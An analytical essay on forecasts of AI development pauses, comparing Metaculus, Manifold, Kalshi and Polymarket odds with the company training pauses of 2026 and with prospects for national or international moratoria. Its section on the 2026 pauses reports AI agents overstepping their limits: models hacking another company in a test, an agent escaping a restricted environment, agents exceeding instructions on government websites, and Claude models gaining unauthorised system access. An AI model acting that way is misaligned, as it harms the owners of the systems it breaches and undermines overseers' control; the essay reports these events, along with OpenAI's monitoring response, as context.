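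| Major tech company pauses or limits AI development, Manifold | May 2026 | 25% | 3 traders, 120 mana | End of 2026 | 0.5 |
| AIPAUSE, Kalshi | 3 June 2026 | 10% | About $5,000 in total | End of 2026 | 0.18 |
| AIPAUSE, Kalshi | 8 June 2026 | 13% | Not known | End of 2026 | 0.25 |

The 25% price on Manifold deserves very little weight because the market had a pool of only 100 mana. If its creator opened it at 50%, a single bet of 73 mana on No would have lowered the price to 25%, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana.

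### Why Manifold's copy had a different price

Manifold's copy of question 21270 had to settle the same way as the original, so differences in wording can't explain the gap between the two sites. Archived snapshots of the market are misleading about how its price moved. The odds appear to have tripled in three months, from 4% in a February 2025 snapshot to 12% in one from May.

Manifold's price fell from 12% in late 2024, when Metaculus was probably near 5%, to 4% by February. The 12% price appears in a copy of the page archived in May, but that copy must hold older data than the February one. It shows 57 traders and 9,225 mana in total bets, exactly as copies from December 2024 and January 2025 do. The February copy shows 59 traders and about 14,000 mana, and total volume can't shrink. The May copy also lists markets about the end of 2024 as if they were still open.

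That drop came with about 5,000 mana in further bets, perhaps from only a few people. Some of them may have been copying Metaculus. The researcher Nikos Bosse recommended doing so after comparing the two sites' forecasts on 64 shared questions, as Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023. Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of them, with an average Brier score of 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107. Bosse did not adjust for Metaculus's larger number of forecasters, so the comparison doesn't prove that polling forecasters works better than a market. But it gives some reason to trust Metaculus more when the two sites disagree about the same event.

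A trader who trusted the Metaculus figure had a reason to close most of the gap, but not all of it. A No share would pay 1 mana if there was no pause, and at 12% it cost 0.88 mana. If the true chance of a pause was 5%, the share was worth 0.95 mana, an expected gain of 8% over about a year. Once the price had fallen to 4%, a No share cost 0.96 mana. To someone who put the chance at 2.5%, it was worth 0.975 mana, an expected gain of less than 2%, and few people would tie up their mana for months for that.

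The joint-statement question had a similar gap. An undated archived copy of the Manifold version shows odds of 16%, with eight traders and 241 mana in bets. With so little trading, the odds may have reflected one or two people's opinions.

### Why Kalshi's price was higher

Kalshi opened its AIPAUSE contract on 19 December 2024. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, when ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in the previous 24 hours, and 13% on Solflare five days later. The market was tiny, though sources disagree on its total volume. A copy of Kalshi's page in Longterm Wiki shows $27,258 by February 2026, while ClearMarket shows only $5,019 in June. Kalshi might be counting the dollar that each contract could pay out, and ClearMarket what traders paid. An average price of about 18 cents would roughly reconcile the two figures.

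Kalshi's prices were several times the 2.5% that Metaculus showed for question 21270 in mid-2025. The most obvious explanation is that Kalshi's contract ran for a year longer. At the Metaculus yearly rate of 0.05, extending question 21270 from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would have raised a mid-2025 forecast from 2.5% to about 7%.

But the Kalshi prices come from June 2026, when the contract had only seven months left, about as long as question 21270 had in mid-2025. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a pause within seven months is about 3%, so the time remaining explains less than one percentage point of the gap. Traders may also have thought that more capable models had made a pause more likely in 2026 than in 2025, but separating that effect from the other causes would require a Metaculus forecast for 2026 with the same wording.

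Kalshi's broader rule could explain much more. It counts a safety pause on any model or in any other AI research, and it includes xAI. If traders saw a 3% chance of a pause as extensive as the one in question 21270, the June prices imply a further 7% to 10% chance of a smaller one. That additional chance seems modest for four companies that run many experiments.

Two Manifold prices from February 2025 give a rough idea of how much a question's breadth affected the odds on a single site. Traders gave a 4% chance to the pause in question 21270 and a 16% chance to OpenAI voluntarily pausing capabilities research and development before 2027. Adjusted for their deadlines, these were yearly rates of 0.05 and 0.09, so the OpenAI question had nearly twice the rate even though it covered only one company. A similar doubling would raise the 3% estimate for Kalshi to about 6%. But a couple of months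 earlier, the copy of question 21270 was at 12% and had the higher rate of the two, so the comparison is weak evidence for any particular number.

Thin trading could account for the rest. A trader who thought the true chance was 3% could buy 100 No contracts at 90 cents and expect to make $7 before fees, after tying up $90 for seven months. In a market with $4 of trading a day, buying even that many might move the price. Few people would study the contract's terms for such a small reward, so a price that was too high could last for months. Cheap contracts on Kalshi have also cost more, on average, than they paid out.

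The broader rule is probably the most important of the three explanations, because it changes the event being forecast. But thin trading makes it impossible to say how many points came from the rule, and could even have kept the price too low if traders who read the terms literally and expected a Yes did not bother to buy.

### Why forecasters expected no pause

Traders on the 2023 Manifold market wrote mostly about competition. One argued that a company that took safety seriously would not slow down, because competitors that did not take it seriously would keep going. Another called the situation a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. Tegmark explained the letter's failure in much the same way. Other traders saw no incentive for companies to announce a delay, or doubted that public concern would grow quickly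 enough.

Traders also considered the companies' behaviour. OpenAI had declined to comment to journalists on the proposed six-month pause, then released a safety policy that didn't mention the risk of human extinction. One trader thought this unlikely behaviour for a company that was planning to slow down. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had urged caution in an interview, but DeepMind's parent company, Google, was creating a "Green Lane" to approve AI products faster. One trader concluded that Hassabis wanted to slow down but Google did not.

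Traders disagreed partly over what counted as a pause. Some thought the market should already have resolved Yes because OpenAI had held back finished models for months of safety checks. Others replied that delaying a release is different from delaying research. The market eventually resolved No, which was consistent with their reading. At least one trader bought No partly "to incentivize yes", a motive unrelated to accuracy.

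Incentives were still a concern three years later. In July 2026, 96 forecasters gave a 10% chance in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, which is about publicly committing to limit how independently a company's AI can act. The reasons listed for a low forecast were the lack of incentives for such a pledge and the push towards more autonomy, while the reason listed for a higher one was that highly visible incidents might force companies to act. The forecast had been 22% in October 2025, with 47 forecasters, but that covered a longer period. The implied yearly rate was about 0.2 both times, so the fall doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

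Companies could also respond to danger by adding safeguards instead of pausing. According to the background text of Manifold's 2026 question, all three major AI companies had released models with stronger safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This gave forecasters a strong reason to expect the same response to the next dangerous capability.

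OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, to pause model development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune. A forecaster who knew this could give a pause low odds only by doubting that a model would reach that level before the forecast's deadline, that OpenAI would acknowledge it, or that the company would keep its commitment.

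## The company pauses of 2026 and what they did to the markets

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity risk. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced four voluntary, partial pauses or delays in their own training. Kalshi's AIPAUSE contract had traded at 10% to 13% in June. OpenAI's August pause was already enough for a Yes on a literal reading of the contract's terms.

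### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. It follows pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

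Other restrictions were still in force on 18 August. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no start date, while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Fortune reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not mention pausing any pretraining.

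The pause followed an internal test in July in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, and also cited the evidence about Astra.

The exact dates of the two-week halt are unclear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, while Fortune (2026) puts it in August. OpenAI described the halt in the past tense, so it had presumably ended by the 18th.

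By contrast, Anthropic had said a few days earlier, on 14 August, that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Anthropic's summer pause

On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, in response to its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios reported that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests of them. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks a model trains on, so a company can withdraw the riskier environments and keep training on the rest.

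Most of the paused reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review or new monitoring tools, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a later report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes a pause on non-essential training and the transfer of about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams. "Non-essential training" sounds broader than what the American reports of Anthropic's post describe, since they mention only the higher-risk environments.

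If the pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 1 September, it was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause. Both can be true, because a company can withdraw some environments without pausing a model. But a forecaster who followed the news closely in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had slowed its training and Anthropic had not.

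### OpenAI's September halt

OpenAI's next pause was much wider. On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model with access to tools) on its latest generation of models. An OpenAI agent had escaped a restricted environment on 20 September, and hours before the announcement the company had disclosed that other agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. ChatGPT and the service that gives other businesses access to OpenAI's models carried on as normal, as 北京商报 reported.

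According to Condon, OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task.

Accounts differ on when the halt began. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a story in The Verge, puts the start on 20 September, the day of the escape. Condon describes a decision made on the 25th. The end is better documented. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training. The halt therefore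 lasted at most 33 days if it began on 20 September, or 28 if it began on the 25th.

None of these accounts makes clear whether OpenAI also stopped pretraining. The October statement mentions only the return of reinforcement learning, which suggests pretraining may have continued throughout or resumed separately.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, until January. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic delays training of next AI models until January*, the company wanted to improve the security around its models and the quality of their alignment. The article does not tie the delay to any particular incident. Amodei also used the announcement to call for legislation to slow AI development.

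The delay applies to runs that had not started. If it lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic must have planned to start them between 20 November and 20 December.

Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research to improve AI capabilities. This slows the use of each model to build the next, but it doesn't stop a training run, and researchers can presumably keep using older models in the meantime. The company says it holds back general release of new models until they meet its safety standards.

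### The four cases under the written rules

The table shows whether each case meets Kalshi's full terms and the criteria of Metaculus question 21270. Question 21270 closed at the start of 2026, so its rows show how it would have resolved with a later deadline.

| Clause | OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic's summer pause | OpenAI's September halt | Anthropic's November delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
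| **Kalshi:** a listed company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Kalshi:** has "paused" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable, since the runs had not begun |
| **Kalshi:** development or training on any model, or other AI research | Yes, reinforcement learning on the latest models | Yes, some reinforcement learning and evaluations | Yes, training and evaluation of the latest models | Yes, pretraining of the next models |
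| **Kalshi:** for safety reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Kalshi:** evidence from the company or *The New York Times*, before 2027 | Yes, OpenAI's post | Yes, Anthropic's post | Yes, OpenAI's statement | Yes, Amodei's post |
| **Kalshi: result** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Probably Yes** |
| **21270:** OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **21270:** announces that it is pausing | Only for the run still on hold | Only for the environments still paused | Yes | Arguable, since the runs had not begun |
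| **21270:** all training runs above a certain size | Unclear, since OpenAI gave no size | No, since Anthropic chose by risk | Probably, unless a large pretraining run continued | Unclear, since only pretraining stopped |
| **21270:** citing safety reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **21270:** any length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **21270: result** | **Unclear** | **No** | **Probably Yes** | **Unclear** |

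OpenAI's August pause is a hard case for question 21270 partly because it is unclear whether the company held back one run or several. OpenAI's post refers to its "largest planned frontier RL run", while Fortune quotes the company as holding back its largest planned "runs". If OpenAI held back several runs and allowed only smaller ones, it in effect set a size limit without stating one, but an administrator could reasonably treat holding back one run as a decision about a single project.

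It is debatable whether Anthropic's delay was a pause, because the company had not begun the training it delayed. In ordinary speech, people pause something already under way. But the 2023 open letter used the word for a period in which labs would not train systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have included runs nobody had started. Question 21270 also concerns a general limit on large runs, which a company would naturally enforce by not starting new ones. The objection seems stronger on Kalshi, where the terms refer to a company having "paused development or training on any model". Anthropic presumably kept preparing, and therefore developing, its next models while their pretraining waited.

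OpenAI's August pause satisfies every clause of Kalshi's contract by itself, so none of this matters much for that market. OpenAI used the word "pause", and the company's own releases count as evidence under the full terms. The short summary on Kalshi's market page requires verification by *The New York Times*, but the newspaper is very unlikely to ignore all of these events.

OpenAI's August post also introduced a monitoring rule that would make the condition in any future contract with Kalshi's wording almost certain to be met. An automated system alerts staff when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's more capable models whenever it involves tools. Even an afternoon's interruption would literally be a pause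 in training for safety reasons, although outsiders might never hear of it.

### Missing settlements

Under Kalshi's terms, the contract expires early if a qualifying event occurs, and Kalshi has to settle it by the following day unless it reviews the outcome. On a literal reading, the contract should have paid Yes soon after 18 August. There is no readily available public record of how or when Kalshi settled it, or of its price after 8 June. Kalshi may have paid Yes in August, or it may have decided that a two-week interruption to one stage of training was not what traders meant by a pause and kept the contract open.

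The decision would have made a large difference to each trader but moved little money overall. A Yes outcome would have earned 90 cents a contract for a trader who bought at 10 cents, the price ClearMarket recorded on 3 June, and 87 cents for one who bought at 13 cents on Solflare five days later. ClearMarket's figure for all trading on the contract since 2024 was about $5,000. The terms set Kalshi's "position accountability" threshold at $25,000 for a single trader.

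Manifold's question on whether a major tech company would pause or limit AI development stood at 25% in May, with three traders. OpenAI's August pause fits the question's examples of concrete action, but OpenAI was still preparing to go public, so it might not have met the requirement of a $100 billion market capitalisation. Anthropic met it when it delayed in November, having completed the largest initial public offering in history just over a week earlier. Its market capitalisation on 30 November was far above the threshold. The criteria also accept a "meaningful limitation", so it matters less whether a delay is a pause. The question should therefore resolve Yes by the end of the year, but the last recorded price is from May.

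The last recorded forecast on question 21270 was 0.1%, in November 2025, and the question's deadline passed more than seven months before OpenAI's announcement. The forecasters were right about 2025, but that doesn't show whether they would have foreseen the pauses of 2026.

### Polymarket's prices after the pauses

Traders did not expect OpenAI's slowdown to delay its products for long. On Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would release Astra by the end of September reached 78% in July. After a public warning about Critical capabilities, it was still about 72% in mid-August, with a 59% chance of a release by 15 September, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Yahoo Finance. The report appeared in Taiwan on 19 August but mentions only OpenAI's 7 August statement that it was slowing Astra's release, so the prices may predate the news of the two-week training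 pause.

By October Polymarket also had a contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month. On 10 October the exchange posted on X that the chance was 40%. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) and told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was too high to ignore, because people had bet real money on it.

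That advice is hard to assess because the financial site didn't say how much money had been traded. The site also warned that a training pause of any duration would hit the chip and data-centre supply chain first. But a pause like the ones that had already happened might have had little effect there, since a company that stops some reinforcement learning for a few weeks can use its chips for other work.

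Even so, a 40% price with three weeks left implies a rate of about nine Anthropic pauses a year, roughly 50 times the rate implied by Kalshi's 10% in June. Traders probably saw a short period of unusually high risk, or thought that the contract's rules were easy to satisfy.

24/7 Wall St. did not explain the price, but several causes are plausible. OpenAI's September halt was in its third week, so traders may have expected Anthropic to follow. Amodei had recently called for slower development. Anthropic had also left some reinforcement learning environments paused at the start of September, and a trader might have hoped that those pauses would count.

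No record of the contract's rules or settlement is readily available. The outcome would have depended on the rules, because Anthropic's known announcements came on 1 September and 30 November, on either side of October. If the rules required a new pause that month, the contract probably resolved No. If any pause still in force counted, it could have resolved Yes, provided some of the environments from the summer were still out of use and the UMA token holders agreed to count them. For a contract that ran until the end of the year, the dispute would have been over whether the November delay was a pause.

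### The event or the rule

In June, Kalshi's traders gave a qualifying pause a 10% chance, and by the end of September three events had met the market's terms. If pauses occurred independently at the rate implied by that price, the chance of three or more before 2027 would have been about 1 in 5,500. This figure exaggerates the traders' error because the pauses were not independent. The companies were responding to a run of similar incidents, and OpenAI's August pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own. A trader could therefore reasonably have expected either no pauses or several.

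Traders in June also didn't know that OpenAI's models would hack another company in July. Suppose a trader had put the chance of a serious public incident before 2027 at 20%, the chance of a pause after one at 40%, and the chance of a pause without one at 2%. Their forecast of a pause would have been 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 10%. This trader would have been unlucky about the incident but reasonable about how companies would respond, and should have raised the forecast to 40% once the hack became public. The price in late July would show whether the market made a similar update. Without that price, we can't tell how much of the low odds in June came from doubt that an incident would happen and how much came from doubt that companies would pause after one.

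The breadth of the rule probably explains more of the error. Anthropic's summer pause met Kalshi's terms even though the company had withdrawn only some of its models' training tasks. Few people would have pictured that if asked in June whether a major AI company would pause research. The trader who complained on Kalshi's page in January that companies routinely pause development understood the contract better than the traders who set its price. Anyone who read the full terms and expected Kalshi's staff to apply them literally should have put the odds well above 13%.

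But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the September halt would probably have satisfied the much stricter question 21270. At the yearly rate implied by Metaculus forecasts in mid-2025, a pause of that kind had about a 3% chance of happening in the last seven months of 2026. One such event doesn't refute a 3% forecast, but it should reduce confidence in it. Someone who in June was 90% confident that the chance was 3%, and thought there was a 10% probability that it was 30%, should consider 30% slightly more likely than 3% after the halt, at about 53%.

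On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, four days after Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not require a pause. Many forecasters had expected competition to prevent a pause. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Fortune suggested that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, as both prepared for stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars. A reputation for caution may have become commercially valuable in a way that traders in 2023 did not foresee.

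Even so, the companies gave up fairly little. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout, and it resumed its most advanced training within five weeks of the September halt. Anthropic's delay is due to last at least six weeks, about a quarter of the minimum in the 2023 letter. The competitive argument was always strongest against a long halt by one company while its rivals continued, and neither company has tried that yet.

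## Odds of a moratorium by national law or international agreement

Forecasters don't expect governments to order a halt soon. Forecasts of the events closest to a true moratorium gave a 20% chance of an American ban by the end of 2037, a 9% chance of a US-China agreement limiting frontier AI before 2029, and a 23% chance of an international moratorium before 2034. Some contracts with "moratorium" or "AI safety" in their titles had much higher prices, up to 93%, but they could resolve Yes even if no training run was interrupted.

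A national law would bind a company's domestic rivals too, which would remove part of the obstacle that made company pauses seem unlikely. But foreign rivals could still keep training, and legislation is slow.

### Federal action in 2026

In July 2026, 820 Metaculus forecasters gave a 21% chance that the U.S. would enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order by the end of the year (question 41193). Enactment would almost certainly not mean a halt, since an AI safety law can require developers to test their models, report incidents or publish safety plans without requiring them to stop training.

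The two developments that the question's page lists as affecting the odds also have little to do with training. A June news report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model raised the odds, but a staggered release affects who gets a finished model and when. A "watered down" executive order lowered the odds, presumably because forecasters doubted that it would meet the question's standard.

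A federal moratorium adopted for safety reasons would presumably count as an AI safety statute or order, so these forecasters should have put its probability below 21%. If they thought one in twenty such statutes or orders would stop frontier training, their forecast of a federal moratorium in 2026 would be about 1%.

Polymarket has a similar contract that excludes executive orders. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rules. The contract resolves Yes if the president signs a bill with at least one of four kinds of provision:

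- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems;
- limits on how developers can train AI, such as a maximum number of parameters or restricted access to training data;
- a ban on using AI for certain purposes;
- a requirement for human oversight of AI systems.

Only the first two provisions could stop frontier training, and even those would not necessarily do so. A copyright law that kept companies from training on news articles would restrict access to training data, but developers could train on other text. A clause in a defence bill that required a human to approve an AI system's choice of targets would appear to satisfy the fourth provision.

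The price looks surprisingly low for rules that broad. A copy of Polymarket's *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* shows 30% on 16 May 2026, and ClearMarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* shows 9% on 3 June, with total trading of $99,000. Traders may have expected a strict reading of the rules or doubted that Congress would pass anything about AI. The price was also easy to move. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, from another site that follows Polymarket, shows a seven-point drop to 23 cents in one day in May, with about $151 of trading.

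Metaculus's 21% and Polymarket's 9% don't necessarily conflict. The figures are about a month apart, and much of the 21% may reflect the chance of an executive order, which a president can sign without waiting for Congress.

### Control over releases

Several markets are about the government's power over finished models. The closest to a licence requirement is Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?*, which traded at 60 cents on 4 June 2026. The price had risen 14.5 points in the previous hour but was still 11 points lower than a day earlier, on $61,100 of trading in 24 hours. Such a review could delay a product, but the developer would already have trained the model.

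On 4 July, a new Polymarket contract on whether the US government would remove public access to another major AI model in 2026 stood at 44 cents, with only $5,500 traded. The rules, reproduced in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*, cover flagship models from 13 American, French and Chinese companies. A removal of any length counts, even if it is a side effect, as it would be if the government forbade a company to supply a model to foreigners and the company responded by withdrawing it from everyone in the United States.

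None of this would require the company to stop training. It could move some of the chips from running the withdrawn model to training its successor. A long ban would reduce the company's revenue and might eventually make frontier training unaffordable, but the contract would have resolved Yes well before then. A related contract on a US ban on an open-source model in 2026 was at 17 cents on 15 July, according to Orrery. That contract covers distribution, access and use by the general public.

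Metaculus has longer-term questions about government power over AI. In June 2025, 18 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the United States government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 (Metaculus, *Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). A year later, 111 forecasters gave a 23% chance that the government would control an American AI company or project before 2029. Control would make a halt easier to order, but a government might equally take over a company to make it train faster.

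### An American ban on training

Few questions are directly about an American ban on training, and most of those have distant deadlines. Manifold's *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*, which had 97 traders, stood at 20% in April 2025. The question resolves Yes if developing certain forms of AI becomes illegal in every US state, by federal law or separate state laws. The ban has to target general capabilities, so outlawing AI-generated pornography or AI for military drones would not count.

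A ban on neural networks with more than 100 billion parameters would count and would probably stop much of today's frontier training. The rules also list a ban on recurrent neural networks, an older design that most leading language models don't use. That ban alone would resolve the question Yes but leave most frontier training legal.

In June 2026, 106 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 39.9% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050. Because the deadline is more than 23 years away, the yearly rate from the formula given earlier is only about 0.02, much the same as for Manifold's ban. The limit could also be too high to affect current training. For example, a cap at ten times the largest run to date would not constrain frontier training until developers reached it.

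Earlier questions of this kind all resolved No. They included a Manifold question, with 80 traders, on whether the government would commit to legal restrictions on large training runs before January 2025, and a Metaculus question on whether the United States would restrict compute before 2026. Metaculus had linked the second question to a forecast of when AI would be able to develop AI software. The 12 forecasters expected this in July 2028 if the government restricted compute, and in April 2027 if it didn't. They apparently thought that restrictions would delay it by about 15 months, although they may also have thought that restrictions were more likely if AI was developing slowly.

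The US government could also try to stop training in other countries. In December 2024, the forecast on the Metaculus question *Will US government forbid an AI training run outside the US* was a 17.5% chance of a prohibition on national security grounds by 2038, based on only two forecasters.

Comparable odds are not readily available for a ban, compute cap or training licence in China, Britain or the EU. This gap matters because almost any international moratorium would need at least one of those governments to join.

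### Moratoria on data centres

The highest odds of a "moratorium" are for one on new data centres. Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* resolves Yes if a bill suspending approvals for new AI data centres or major expansions "anywhere in the United States" becomes law by the end of 2026. A moratorium on all data centres also counts, as does a law that a court blocks or that takes effect later. In mid-May 2026 the price was 93%, with $50,303 of trading since the contract opened in December.

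PolyPulse's page on the same contract had shown a price of 25.5% with 294 days remaining, or about 12 March. Polymarket's summary attributes much of the high price to the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced on 25 March. The act would halt new data centres nationwide until there were safeguards for energy, the environment and local communities. Most bills in Congress never become law, so introducing one could hardly justify odds of 93%.

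State action is a better explanation. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop state agencies and municipalities approving data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*, 2026). The House vote was 79 to 62. The bill evidently did not take effect, because three months later *New York will lead the way* (Sataua, 2026) described New York as the first state to enact a statewide moratorium. Even so, traders in May could reasonably have thought that some state would enact a moratorium by December.

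Local bans could have mattered even more. According to Polymarket's summary, 54 were already in force across 20 states. The words "anywhere in the United States" seem to cover a ban in a single town, and the rules don't limit the contract to federal or state law. But towns usually pass ordinances, which traders might not regard as bills, and the primary source for settlement is "official information from the US Government".

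Local bans explain the jump only if many traders changed their minds about whether a local ban was enough to settle the contract. At least one of the 54 bans was probably already in force in March, when the price was only about 25%. If everyone had agreed that a local ban was enough, the contract should have settled almost as soon as a town adopted one, but it was still open on 12 June, when Struct recorded 260 traders.

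A trader could have reached 93% without being sure that local bans would count. For example, a 50% chance that they would count and an 86% chance that a state would pass a moratorium by December give the contract a value of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.86 = 0.93. No public explanation of the jump or ruling on local bans is readily available, so it is hard to say how much each possibility contributed. In a list of mid-May trades on Struct, at prices of roughly 91 to 95 cents for Yes, all but one were for less than $100.

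New York's moratorium exposed another problem with the wording. The state legislature passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, according to Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium on hyperscale data centres by executive order, effective until July 2027. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, but Polymarket's rules require a bill to pass into law. Read literally, those rules mean that the order would not settle the contract on whether a moratorium would pass unless Hochul also signed the bill.

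In July, Kalshi's traders gave a 40% chance that at least two states would adopt a data-centre moratorium. Polymarket's higher price is compatible with this, since its contract can resolve Yes with one state, or perhaps one town. If New York's order counts toward Kalshi's two, one more state would be enough.

Neither contract measures the odds of a halt on frontier training, because a construction moratorium leaves existing data centres running and companies can train new models in them. Companies can often replace old chips with better ones, unless that counts as a major expansion under the law. They can also build in another state or rent capacity abroad.

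A national construction ban would be harder to avoid, but it would still mainly limit the growth of training. A company that had planned to double its computing capacity within a year would end the year with half the capacity it had planned, but it could train frontier models throughout. It could also give training a larger share of its chips by serving fewer customers. A ban lasting many years might considerably limit the size of training runs, but the contract would have paid out when the law passed.

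### A treaty or a US-China agreement

Proposals for an international halt are much more demanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications.

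Manifold's question on an international moratorium before 2034 is the closest match to this plan. In March 2026 its price was 23%, with nine traders and about 3,300 mana in bets. The plan's limits on training would probably be strict enough to meet the question's requirements, but a coalition of the United States and China would qualify only if the European Union and Britain joined or if the coalition committed to coercing countries that stayed out.

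No forecast for the superintelligence ban proposed in the 2025 statement is readily available. The Manifold question comes closest, since a ban on training beyond a capability threshold could target superintelligence while allowing less capable models.

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This is probably the most informative of the international forecasts, because it is recent, has a fairly near deadline and drew many more forecasters than the others. A limit could be looser than a halt, since the two governments might agree to cap training runs at a size that neither country's developers had reached.

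Manifold had a similar question with a much shorter deadline, in a group called *AI Singularity (props)*. Traders in March 2026 put the probability at 6% that an agreement before 2027 would restrict frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction. The group had ten traders, and an AI system manages the market and searches the web for evidence. The implied yearly rate is about 0.08, twice that of the Metaculus forecast, even though the Manifold question is narrower because it specifies a motive. With so few traders, the price may have stayed at 6% only because nobody wanted to tie up mana until December to correct it.

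A treaty could also require something much weaker than a limit. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so an agreement only to report large training runs to each other would presumably qualify. In July 2025, the forecast probability that both countries would join such a treaty was 19% before 2030, 30% before 2035 and 40% before 2040. By August, when Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed 22 forecasters, the first two figures had dropped to 16% and 25%.

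Diplomacy has so far been even more modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue in which the two sides would share their assessments of specific risks and their methods for reducing them, without negotiating. It suggests that this might lead to mutual understandings like the one in 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed, without a formal agreement, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar statement about AI would fall short of a treaty, and even further short of an enforced moratorium.

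Other Manifold questions concern steps that could come before a halt or happen without one. One is about whether official US-China talks will produce a commitment to a specific, shared framework for testing AI safety. Both countries could use the same tests and keep training. Another, *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, resolves yes if even one country ratifies a proposed treaty by the end of 2030, and that country could have no frontier developers.

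A Manifold question about a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 covers more than a moratorium. To resolve yes, it requires two of three things: an agreement among at least three of the five leading AI countries to limit or pause some development, voluntary slowdowns at three of the five leading labs, or substantial regulatory barriers in three of those countries. The slowdown must also be a success for AI safety advocates. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some training voluntarily. If a third leading lab did the same and all three slowdowns were significant enough, the second condition would be met, and regulation that didn't stop anyone from training could meet the third.

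### The case for and against a joint halt

Forecasters who give a treaty low odds can cite the temptation for countries to defect from it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as arguing that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that shortly after the 2025 statement, the chief executive of China's Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

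In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, this argument is strongest when two states are nearly level. Each has the most to gain from cutting corners to get ahead, and the only stable outcome is a race unless both think losing control would be very harmful. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, because losing the race would do less harm. It is also easier to sustain if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as governments and the public become more worried about losing control of AI.

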